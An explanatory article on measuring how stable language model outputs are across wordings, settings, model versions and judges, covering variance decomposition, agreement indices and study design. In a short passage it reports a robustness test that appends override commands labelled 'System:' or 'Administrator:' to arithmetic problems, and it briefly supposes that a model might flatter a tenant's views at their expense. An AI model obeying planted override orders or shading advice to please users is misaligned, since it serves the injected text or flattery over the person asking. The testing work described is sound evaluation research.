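# Stability analysis of language model outputs: varying prompts, settings and models to tell robust patterns from artifacts

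## What is varied, and what a stable result is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then train it further to follow instructions. It can then answer questions, write software or sort newspaper articles by topic. A prompt is the text that a person or another program sends to the model. Differently worded prompts with the same meaning can produce different answers, and so can the same prompt sent twice.

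Stability analysis studies these differences. An investigator deliberately changes something about the request or the system, sends the request again, and records which results change and which stay the same. This matters because people draw general conclusions from particular outputs, such as that one model knows more chemistry than another, that a model leans to the left, or that populist language in a parliament has doubled. Each conclusion rests on one wording, one combination of settings and one version of one model, and the investigator could usually have chosen others just as reasonably. A robust pattern is a finding that holds across those reasonable choices. A configuration artifact is a finding that appears only under some of them and that somebody mistakes for a property of the model or the parliament.

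### From prompt to answer

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. For Anthropic's Claude, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model takes the tokens so far and computes a score for every token that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. This process produces one-word answers as well as essays. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) point out in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* that when a researcher asks for a label such as "populist", the model predicts the label token by token rather than looking up a category.

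Take a tenant who writes: "I rented a flat for three years. The landlord is keeping £300 of my deposit for scuffed paint. Should I (A) accept this, (B) negotiate, or (C) go to the small claims court?" Suppose that the model's scores for the letters A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0, and ignore every other token. The usual formula for the probability of token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

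where *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, B has a probability of 67%, A 24% and C 9%. At 0.5, B rises to 87%. At 2 it falls to 51%, and C climbs to 19%. The order of the three letters never changes; temperature only controls how often the sampling departs from the favourite. A user who sets nothing still gets some temperature: AWS's *Request and Response*, a manual page for Claude on Amazon's cloud service, gives a range from 0 to 1 and a default of 1.

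Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and setting the temperature to zero requests it. Anthropic warns that the same input may still produce different text at temperature zero, because of how the model is served. Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the tenant could receive A or B (together 91%) but never C.

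Many recent models also write out intermediate working before they answer, and a reasoning effort setting controls how much. On the newest models, this setting has partly replaced temperature and top-p. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra does not offer. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that including them can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. An investigator using such models can repeat a request and measure how much the answers differ, but cannot reduce the randomness to see what remains. Much of the published advice about temperature therefore does not apply to these models.

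The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. A model version is one fixed state of the trained model. Anthropic puts a date in the names of some versions. According to its *Choosing a model*, models with the same date are identical and do not change. A name without a date may be only a pointer to a model. For instance, OpenAI sends requests for "gpt-5.6" to "gpt-5.6-sol". Companies also retire versions. Anthropic set November 30, 2026 as the date for removing the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own service.

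### The parts of a configuration

The configuration is everything besides the question's content that can affect the result. An official list of its parts exists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of ten governments and public authorities, among them Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to document how they format prompts, which sampling settings and reasoning effort they use, which company serves the model, whether its safeguards are on, how many times they try each question and how they score the replies. A perturbation is a deliberate change to one such part. The tenant's question can go through all of them:

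| Part of the configuration | A change to that part alone |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Should I" becomes "Would you advise me to" |
| Format | The three options stand on separate lines instead of in a sentence |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1 instead of 0.5 |
| Reasoning effort | "High" instead of "low" |
| Model and version | The same request goes to last year's version |
| Serving hardware | A different company runs the same downloadable model on its own machines |
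| Surrounding software | A new system prompt, a web-search tool or a safety filter |
| Scoring method | A person, instead of a second language model, decides which option a long reply recommends |

A language model in that scoring role is an LLM judge.

Such variation is common in practice. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used software packages for running GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One package adds "Let's think step by step", and another requires a last line in a fixed format. Only some send a system prompt, and the default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The choice of scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop, can matter more. On a test of programming agents, changing the scaffold moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

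Changing one part while holding the others fixed is often hard because there is always run-to-run variation, the difference between outputs when the user changes nothing. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for one model on GPQA-Diamond, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much, so that range alone doesn't show that the settings had an effect. A perturbation has an effect only if it changes the outputs more than repetition does. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) checks for this by sampling many replies to the original request and to the changed one, then testing whether the two distributions differ and by how much.

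Scoring also adds variation. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) measured this separately from variation in generation. Models generated each classification scheme five times, and a fixed formula scored the results, so any difference in score came from the generation. Separately, an LLM judge scored each finished scheme five times to show how much its scores varied for the same scheme.

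An investigator who changes one part of a setup may unintentionally change others, or change nothing. Epoch AI found a route to one model on which the reasoning-effort setting never correctly reached the provider, and performance was the same at all three levels. Anyone testing sensitivity to effort over that route would have reported perfect stability. A new model version can bring a new tokenizer. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the same text can take roughly 30% more tokens on Claude Fable 5 than on models before Claude Opus 4.7, so an unchanged limit on reply length allows less text. Developers can also have the service send requests refused by Fable 5's safety filters to another model, in which case a single experiment collects answers from two models. OpenAI's GPT-5 combines a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Afridi, Ullah and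 colleagues (2026) conclude in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that "the model" and "the deployed system" are no longer easy to separate. For an outside investigator, the appropriate unit of study is often the whole service on a given date.

### Changes that should alter the answer, and changes that should not

A meaning-preserving change leaves the correct answer, or the decision at stake, as it was. The advice should therefore stay the same if the tenant types "depsoit" or if the options appear in the order court, negotiate, accept. Other edits change the facts of the case, and the advice should change with them. Scuffs after three years are probably ordinary wear, while scuffs after three weeks, or a hole in the wall, give the landlord a better claim. Both kinds of edit can look equally small. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) uses a data set of 1,400 groups of sentences, in which "What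 is the official language of France?" appears with a rewording about which language holds official status there and with a different question about the national currency.

A test is much more informative if it includes changes that should alter the response as well as harmless edits. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applies seven kinds of change to 100 school arithmetic problems. Six should leave the answer unchanged: paraphrase, misspelling, layout, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, for example by leaving out a quantity or adding an impossible premise, so the model should refuse rather than give a number. The stronger of the four models coped well with rewording, noise and layout, but all four did badly on impossible premises, where they still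 computed an answer. If the test had included only the first six kinds of change, this habit of always computing an answer would have looked like stability.

Researchers need to check that a paraphrase has kept the meaning, because rewriting can change more than intended. Golsefid required every answer-preserving variant to keep the original numbers. For four of the six families, automatic checks also tested whether the new text still implied the old and whether the answer was intact. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), edits that changed the meaning shifted a model's internal activity more than superficial control edits did. But rewrites that supposedly kept the meaning also shifted it strongly, sometimes more. The rewrites had mixed changes of content with changes of surface form, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of meaning. Even reordering, which is harmless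 for a list of three options, can change the meaning when the items are steps in a recipe.

Investigators can reasonably disagree about how to classify some changes, and the model's output cannot settle the question. If the tenant signs with a name that suggests a particular ethnic background, most people would call a change in the advice discrimination, since the law on deposits does not depend on the name. But a name can also hint weakly at the writer's country or first language, and a plainer explanation might then be a kindness. If the tenant adds "please" or writes rudely, a change of tone in the reply seems fair, but a change of recommendation seems less so. If the tenant mentions being a libertarian who distrusts courts, advice that leans towards negotiation might respect a real preference, or it might flatter the tenant at a cost of £300.

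Whether a result is an artifact depends on whether the feature being varied should affect the answer. A researcher might collect 500 disputes between landlords and tenants and report that a model tends to side with landlords. If the tilt vanishes when the options appear in reverse order, it was an artifact, since nobody thinks that order bears on who is right. If it vanishes when the prompt describes the landlord as a company instead of a retired neighbour, one reader will see an artifact and another a sensible response to a relevant fact. Golsefid's list of variations includes a similar case, conflicting instructions, which range from mild suggestions to commands marked "System:" or "Administrator:". Under these instructions, every model's accuracy fell below 80% of its starting level. That is a failure only if the model should still answer the original problem after someone has appended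 an order to override it. Golsefid takes that view, and only an LLM judge checks whether this family of variations preserves the prompt's meaning. A critic could reply that a user who adds an instruction has asked for something new.

So the investigator has to defend the classification, preferably before seeing any results. In the tenant's case, the investigator would state that the recommendation must stay the same while tone and length may vary, and would ask a few housing lawyers who have not seen the model's replies whether both versions of the question should get the same advice.

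### Stable with respect to what

Stability is the degree to which a result stays the same across a stated set of perturbations, and sensitivity is the degree to which it changes under one of them. A claim that a model is stable is therefore incomplete unless it names the perturbations. For example, a model's advice to the tenant may stay the same under every typo but change when the options are reordered. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), a general treatment of the idea for computer systems, likewise calls robustness relative and a matter of degree.

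Stability alone does not make an output good. A model that answers "A" to every multiple-choice question gives the same output under any paraphrase, at any temperature, on any hardware and on every run. But it scores only 25% on a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly, and if A means accepting the landlord's deduction, it recommends that to every tenant. Two perturbations reveal the problem. If the options are reversed so that A means going to court, the model's advice changes from accepting the deduction to suing, even though the letter stays the same. If the scuffs are replaced with a burst pipe that the landlord neglected, the advice should change but doesn't.

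Barrie and colleagues call stability a necessary but not sufficient condition for accuracy. It is certainly not sufficient, but it is strictly necessary only for perfect accuracy. A classifier that errs at random on one item in twenty is unstable, yet still far better than a model that always answers "A". Instability is a reason to recheck the prompt, the categories or the data, but it does not prove that most of the answers are wrong.

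### Same output, equivalent request, same conclusion

Studies of stability test whether the same request gives the same output, whether an equivalent request gives the same output, and whether a conclusion based on many outputs still holds. These questions are easy to confuse, but a positive answer to one does not answer the other two.

Barrie and colleagues test repetition of the same request separately from equivalent rewordings of it. To study repetition, they ran one prompt 30 times over the same set of up to 500 texts. To study rewording, they had a separate program paraphrase the prompt and then applied each version to the same texts, keeping the annotating model and its settings fixed. A model at temperature zero could be very stable under repetition, giving our tenant the answer B a hundred times in a row, and still switch to A when "Should I" became "Would you advise me to".

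When repeating a run, the investigator also has to decide what counts as the same result. Two replies may share no sentence yet both recommend negotiation. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) proposes that a replication should count as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if the text differs. The paper uses "replicability" for the same data and the same model, "robustness" for the same data under other reasonable models, versions or prompts, and "reproducibility" for the same model on new data. Other fields swap some of these terms, so the safest way to interpret such a claim is to check what the researchers held constant.

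Conclusions can be more stable than the outputs they are based on. *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025) asked several models to propose statistical descriptions of how people choose between alternatives, five times each under fixed settings. The proposals and their fit to the data varied from run to run, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. Conclusions can also be less stable than the outputs. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they recovered the structure of a prompt, then varied the analysis. The full ranking did not hold, though a change of analysis can alter such a result even when the outputs stay the same.

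Averages can also hide instability. A model may label a set of speeches with the same overall accuracy in every run but mislabel different speeches each time. If a few of the labels that change belong to observations with a large influence on a regression, the estimate changes even though the accuracy score does not. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore recommend recomputing the final estimate for each run and examining how much the estimates vary.

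## Measuring stability and dividing variation among its sources

Suppose that a model scores 71%, 74%, 75%, 75% and 80% on one test under five wordings of the instructions. The simplest summary is the spread, the highest score minus the lowest:

spread = max(*a*ᵥ) − min(*a*ᵥ)

where *a*ᵥ is the score under wording *v*. Here it is 9 percentage points. The spread shows how much a developer could gain by reporting only the best wording. But it depends on just two of the scores, and trying more wordings can widen it but never narrow it, so a spread over five wordings is not comparable with a spread over five hundred. The standard deviation uses every score:

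*s* = √[ Σᵥ (*a*ᵥ − *ā*)² / (*V* − 1) ]

where *V* is the number of wordings and *ā* the average score. In this case it is 3.2 points. Part of that may be run-to-run variation, which repeated runs of one wording would reveal.

Both measures compare only average scores. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, point out that accuracy does not distinguish a model that gives the same wrong answer under every wording from one that gives a new wrong answer each time. Their own index works with probabilities. It takes the reply *y*ⱼ that the model gave to prompt *x*ⱼ and asks how much its probability changes under another prompt *x*ᵢ with the same intent:

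ψ = 1/[*V*(*V* − 1)] · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) · |log [*P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) / *P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)]|

Dividing by *L*ⱼ, the reply's length in tokens, keeps long replies from dominating the index. If the probability of B falls from 95% to 55% between two prompts, the index is above zero even though the model answers B to both. However, the index requires the model's token probabilities, which users of commercial services often cannot get.

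Other measures need only the answers. The total agreement rate over *N* runs is the share of items on which all *N* runs gave the same answer. The rate falls as *N* grows, so it means little unless *N* is reported with it. If a model gives its usual answer to a question 95% of the time, five runs will all give that answer 77% of the time, but twenty runs will do so only 36% of the time.

For a single item, the Simpson index measures how concentrated the answers are:

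Σₖ *p*ₖ²

where *p*ₖ is the share of replies that gave answer *k*. Economists use the same formula, under the name Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If the tenant from the earlier example sends the deposit question 32 times and receives "negotiate" 24 times and "go to court" 8 times, the index is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. That is the chance that two replies drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, agree. Complete agreement gives 1, and an even split between two answers gives 0.5.

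When the finding is a ranking of models, the investigator can compare the rankings that two wordings produce. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of models and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*C*) and in opposite orders (*D*). Without ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Five models make ten pairs, so if the top two swap places and the rest keep their ranks, τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. It is also 0.8 if only the bottom two swap, although only the first swap would matter to someone choosing the best model.

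### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement looks impressive when one label is much more common than the others. Imagine that a model labels 100 speeches twice. Both runs call 95 speeches "not populist" and one "populist", and they disagree about four. Agreement is 96%, yet the runs agree on only one of the five speeches that either of them called populist. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between human coders, corrects for this:

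α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of labels on the same speech that differ. *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the speeches. Here *D*ₒ is 0.04 and *D*ₑ is about 0.058, so α is only 0.32. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives about 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number. If every label is the same, as with the model that always answers "A", *D*ₑ is zero and α is undefined.

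Barrie and colleagues build their Prompt Stability Score on alpha. To measure stability within one prompt, they treat each repeated run as a coder. They recompute alpha after every run, using all the runs so far, to see when the estimate settles, and also compute it for each pair of consecutive runs. To measure stability between prompts, they treat each paraphrase as a coder. The paraphrasing program has its own temperature, separate from the labelling model's, and they tested 25 values between 0.1 and 5, with ten paraphrases at each. Paraphrases stay close to the original prompt at low temperatures but can become garbled at high ones, so a falling score there is little evidence of how stable the labels would be under rewordings that a sensible researcher might choose.

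They use 0.8 as a rough mark of strong agreement, a convention from work with human coders, but warn against treating it as a pass mark. Most of their tasks gave consistent results under a fixed prompt. Under mild paraphrase, the scores for several tasks dropped below 0.8 or swung widely, including labelling news articles by tone and tweets by their stance on Donald Trump. These results come mainly from GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Their method of diagnosing a low score is still useful. On survey answers about the country's most important issue, agreement rose sharply once they removed replies that were not in the requested format, which showed that the problem was mostly formatting. The same filter barely helped when the task was to predict votes from short voter profiles that omitted party and ideology. Those profiles contained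 too little information to predict a vote, and rewording the prompt could not fix that.

The full set of about 3.1 million labels cost roughly $158. Samples of 2% of the data cost about $3 and showed the same basic trends for most data sets.

### Variation between items and within them

Alpha gives one number for one kind of change. To learn where variation comes from, the investigator has to divide it. For any score *Y* on a set of items, the law of total variance gives

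Var(*Y*) = variance between the items' averages + average variance within items

In a hypothetical example, a model answers four questions under each of four wordings. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and repeating a request never changes the answer.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
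| Question 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Eight of the sixteen answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The question averages are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and their variance is 0.125. The variance within each question is zero for questions 1 and 2 and 0.25 for questions 3 and 4, so the average is 0.125. Half of the total variance is therefore due to wording. Yet every wording scores 50%, so the spread and the standard deviation across wordings are both zero. The total agreement rate across the four wordings is 50%, and alpha, with "right" and "wrong" as the labels, is 0.375. Any of the four wordings can be used to measure the model's average score, but not to get its answer to question 3, which changes with the wording.

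Suppose question 4 is right under wordings A and B instead of C and D. A and B then score 75%, C and D score 25%, and the spread is 50 points. The law of total variance still gives the same two halves, because it only separates items from everything else. The second half can be split further into the effect of wording on the whole test and an interaction between item and wording, meaning that a wording helps on some questions and hurts on others. The effect on the whole test rises from 0 in the table to 0.0625 in the altered version, and the interaction falls from 0.125 to 0.0625. Adding questions helps with the interaction, which tends to cancel over a long test, but not with the effect on the whole test.

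Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the two-part division to comparisons between models. Wang calls the variance between questions data noise and the variance within them prediction noise. If two models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so the covariance is large and much of the data noise disappears. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, comparing the averages of two models that each solve about half of the problems can establish a difference only if it is at least about 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many tests, Wang found that prediction noise was usually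 the larger part of the noise that remained after pairing. Repetition therefore helps much more in deciding which of two models is better than in estimating one model's score, where nothing cancels the differences in difficulty between questions.

Whether differences in question difficulty count as error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, suits generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because the questions are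 fixed, so their difficulty adds no uncertainty. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

NIST also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, using results from 22 models on three benchmarks. In one comparison, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about a table of penguins and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the penguin problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions.

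### Several sources at once

Educational researchers faced the same problem long before language models existed. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, but also on the topic, the examiner and the day. In 1972 Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory, which calls each source of unwanted variation a facet. A first study estimates the variance components, which are the amounts of variance due to pupils, each facet and each interaction. A second step, the decision study, uses those estimates to predict the precision of other designs and work out how many topics or examiners a dependable mark requires.

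Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, transfers the method to language models that rate how appropriately learners of English phrase a request to a professor. The example has 120 requests, four wordings of the rating instructions, three models and five repeats, which makes 7,200 ratings. Kishore simulated all of them from chosen variances, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about any real model. Repeated runs of one configuration agreed very well, with alphas between 0.91 and 0.94. The generalizability coefficient was much lower. This is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the requests,

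*E*ρ² = σ²(requests) / [σ²(requests) + σ²(relative error)]

where relative error includes everything that would put the requests in a different order. For a single rating by one model under one wording it was 0.74. Five repeats raised it only to 0.78. Four ratings spread over two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88, with one request to a model fewer. The high alphas had measured only whether one model under one wording agreed with itself.

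If the level of the scores matters as well as their order, for example when there is a pass mark, the error must also include how harshly or leniently each wording and model scores overall. A separate coefficient that includes this error was 0.67 for the single rating.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends this approach to benchmarks and safety tests under the name "total evaluation error". Each score is the sum of a general average and several deviations from it:

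*Y* = μ + item + wording + temperature + model + two-way interactions + residual

The residual contains the run-to-run variation. When the language models act as judges, "model" stands for the judge. This is a mixed model, which treats some sources of variation as random and others as fixed. Items and wordings are random because the investigator could have drawn others from the same population and wants a conclusion about that population. Taking more of them reduces the error they cause. Temperature and language model are fixed because they are particular choices, and there is no natural population of temperatures to average over. For fixed sources, Messing recommends showing how the result changes from one choice to another.

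A researcher who will only ever use the three models in a study can treat them as fixed, but one who wants to say what capable language models in general would decide has to treat them as a very small sample. In Kishore's example, treating the models as fixed raises the coefficient for four wordings and three models from 0.93 to 0.98 with the same data, but the higher figure supports a claim about only those three models.

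### Why more questions may not help

Once the components are known, a projection formula predicts the error of any planned study. For one model at one temperature, and leaving out the terms for interactions with temperature, Messing's version is

Var(average score) = σ²ᵢ/*N* + σ²ᵥ/*V* + σ²ᵢᵥ/(*NV*) + σ²ₑ/(*NVR*)

with *N* items, *V* wordings and *R* repeats of each combination. The four variances belong to items, wordings, the interaction of item and wording, and repeats. The square root of the result is the standard error.

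Suppose that a pilot study gives variances of 0.16 for items, 0.0004 for wording, 0.04 for item by wording and 0.02 for repeats. Wording makes up less than 0.2% of the variance of a single answer, but it limits precision when a study uses only one wording. The term 0.0004/*V* then stays at 0.0004 however many items there are, so the standard error cannot fall below √0.0004 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The next table compares the full standard error with the usual one, which uses only the item scores.

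| Design | Requests | Full standard error | Usual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 wording | 100 | 5.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 items, 1 wording | 1,000 | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 items, 1 wording | 10,000 | 2.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 items, 1 wording, 5 repeats | 5,000 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 items, each under 5 wordings | 5,000 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
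| 1,000 items, 200 under each of 5 wordings | 1,000 | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

With 100 items, the usual figure is nearly right. With 10,000, it is less than a quarter of the true figure, so the largest study gives the most misleading impression of precision. Repeating everything five times barely improves precision. The last design needs a small change to the formula because each item appears in only one wording, but it costs no more than the second design and is far more precise. However, it cannot separate an item's difficulty from the effect of the wording it was given, so it is better suited to a main study than to a pilot.

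The example also shows why a percentage of variance needs a label saying which variance it refers to. Wording accounts for 0.2% of the variance of a single answer, but for 65% of the variance of the average score in the study with 1,000 items and one wording.

### Measured components

Messing estimated such components on real outputs. In the safety study, four models answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, which left 141 replies after three refusals were removed. Three LLM judges classified every reply as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the judging instructions and at three temperatures, eight times for each combination. That took 50,760 requests and cost about $12. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the interaction of item and judge accounts for about 44% of the total variance, and wording and temperature for less than 5% each. The judges broadly agreed on how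 many replies were safe but disagreed about which ones. Better judges might not fix this, because in a separate check the interaction's share was 61% with three leading models of early 2026 as judges, against 24% with the original three.

Spending money on refining the judging instructions would therefore have done little to improve precision. Using three wordings and three judges, with no repeats, cut the standard error by 49% compared with using one of each, at nine times the cost. The full set of five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

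The order of the shares is more reliable than their exact sizes. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and with such lopsided data the sizes depend on the scale of the analysis. When Messing modelled the log-odds instead of the probability, the share for item and judge rose from 44% to 87%, though it remained the largest component.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by contrast, differences in difficulty between questions made up 43% of the variance, differences in which questions each model could answer 21%, and repeats 20%. The general effect of wording was below 1%. BrittleBench, a 2026 set of experiments, attributes up to half of the variance in performance to changes that preserve meaning, but it made different changes to different tests. A language model wrote the five MMLU wordings as close rephrasings of one instruction, so Messing treats estimates from such wordings as a lower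 limit. Averaging over wordings was still worthwhile despite their small effect, because once a simulated study had used all 200 available questions, only additional wordings reduced its error further. The best plan had roughly half the error of a single-wording plan at the same cost.

The usual standard errors were too small in each study, by 43% for the safety ratings and by 57% for MMLU. The MMLU figure is harder to interpret because the fuller standard error also covers the choice of the model under test. For the MMLU score of one given model, the usual 95% intervals still contained the true value 93% of the time, compared with 80% for the safety ratings and only 49% for ratings of political ideology on a numerical scale. Intervals that included all the components of variation contained the true value 93% of the time for both sets of ratings.

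Developers can also exploit variation that nobody measures. In a simulation based on the ideology ratings, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best gained 0.26 points on a five-point scale without any improvement in the model. Averaging over eight wordings cut this gain by only 12%, because most of the gain came from the choice of judge. Averaging over five wordings and three judges cut it by 46%.

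In one study, Messing compared the LLM judges' labels with those of nine people, who had decided which of two countries each of 50 replies about state institutions favoured. Single configurations of the judges matched the human majority between 66% and 84% of the time, and 76% on average. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement, better than 73% of the single configurations but worse than the best of them. Accuracy was lower on replies where the configurations varied more, with a correlation of −0.68. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since configurations that give different labels to the same reply cannot all be right. It is still useful because researchers can measure disagreement without human labels and send the replies with the most disagreement to a person first.

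None of these methods can detect an error that all the models share. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated models, worth 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The composite rating still had high generalizability and agreed with the human raters as well as the human raters agreed with each other. The preference appeared only when Kishore tested whether length predicted the gap between the model and human scores. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found something similar in real data. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much each class later learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Much of the rest was common to all the models, so switching models or rewriting the prompt would not have removed it.

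### Wordings that measure the same thing

This arithmetic assumes that the wordings all ask the same question. Kishore calls a paraphrase that adds a criterion a different instrument. Suppose one prompt asks whether a speech contains populist language and another asks whether it attacks elites. A speech that praises ordinary people and attacks nobody may deserve a different label under each. The variance between these prompts reflects different definitions of populism, and averaging their results gives a score for a mix of two concepts that nobody intended to measure.

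The opposite mistake is to use wordings that barely differ. Swapping "label" for "classify" in five places will produce a small wording component and a small standard error, but neither applies to the prompt another research team would have written. Kishore suggests fixing the rating criteria first, then varying only features that should not matter, such as the order of the criteria, the role the prompt assigns to the model and the layout of the reply.

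### A procedure for a small study

The following steps suit a researcher who wants to estimate a quantity such as the share of populist speeches in a parliament. They combine the pilot design that Messing recommends with checks from Kishore and from Barrie and colleagues.

1. Write down the conclusion that the study should support and the configurations that it should cover. Decide which sources are samples (normally speeches and wordings) and which are fixed choices (normally the model version and the sampling settings).
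2. Fix the definition of populism, including the treatment of borderline cases. Write six to ten wordings of the instructions that apply it, and ask two people who know the subject to reject any that change its meaning.
3. Draw at least 30 speeches at random. Run each one under every wording five times, with the same model version and settings. With six wordings this takes 900 requests. Keep the raw replies.
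4. Count the replies that ignore the requested format, separately for each wording. Choose a rule for handling them before looking at the results, and check whether the other rule would change the conclusion.
5. Calculate the share of populist speeches under each wording, then the spread and the standard deviation. Calculate alpha across the repeats of one wording and again across the wordings. If the repeats disagree, look at the speeches involved before rewriting the prompt, as some may be ambiguous to any reader.
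6. Fit the mixed model. In the statistical language R, with the package lme4, the formula is `score ~ 1 + (1|item) + (1|wording) + (1|item:wording)`. The output gives the four variances that the projection formula needs.
7. Put these variances into the formula with different numbers of speeches, wordings and repeats, and choose the most precise design that the budget allows. Treat the wording component with suspicion, because six wordings determine it only roughly. An estimate of zero does not show that wording has no effect, so it is safer to keep several wordings in any case.
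8. Run the main study and report a standard error that includes the wording term. Repeat part of it with a second model and give that result separately, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.
9. Have people label a random subsample without seeing the model's labels. Test whether the model's errors depend on features that should be irrelevant, such as the length of the speech or the party of the speaker.

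## Why a small change in wording can change an answer

When the tenant misspells "deposit" as "depsoit", the question keeps its meaning, but the tokenizer splits the word into different pieces, so the model starts its calculation from different numbers. This usually shifts the probabilities of the possible answers a little, and sometimes that small shift produces a different answer.

### Near-ties

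Suppose that only "negotiate" and "go to court" are in play, and that the score for "negotiate" is higher by *g*. This gap is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "negotiate" is

*p* = 1 / [1 + exp(−*g*)]

A gap of 0.4 gives a *p* of 0.60. If a rewording moves the gap by 0.6 towards court, *g* becomes −0.2 and *p* falls to 0.45. Greedy decoding then switches from "negotiate" to "go to court", while sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce about 15 fewer replies in every hundred recommending negotiation. With a gap of 4.0, the same shift lowers *p* only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the greedy answer stays the same.

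Evidence from short answers supports this account. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes and accents from French questions or added typing errors, then tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they sorted the questions it had answered correctly before the edits into four groups by the difference in probability between its top two answers. In all six models, answers turned wrong most often in the group with the smallest differences. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, even under the heavier edits.

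*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about medical images. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers. When a question whose answer flipped under paraphrase was compared with one whose answer did not, the first had higher entropy about 82% of the time. Setting aside the fifth of questions with the highest entropy cut the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%.

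The gap between two answers may be small partly because of how they are phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a science test in which "mutualism" beat "parasite-host", partly because it is shorter and more common. When the researchers allowed for other phrasings of the options, some correct answers lost this advantage and became wrong, while some wrong answers became correct.

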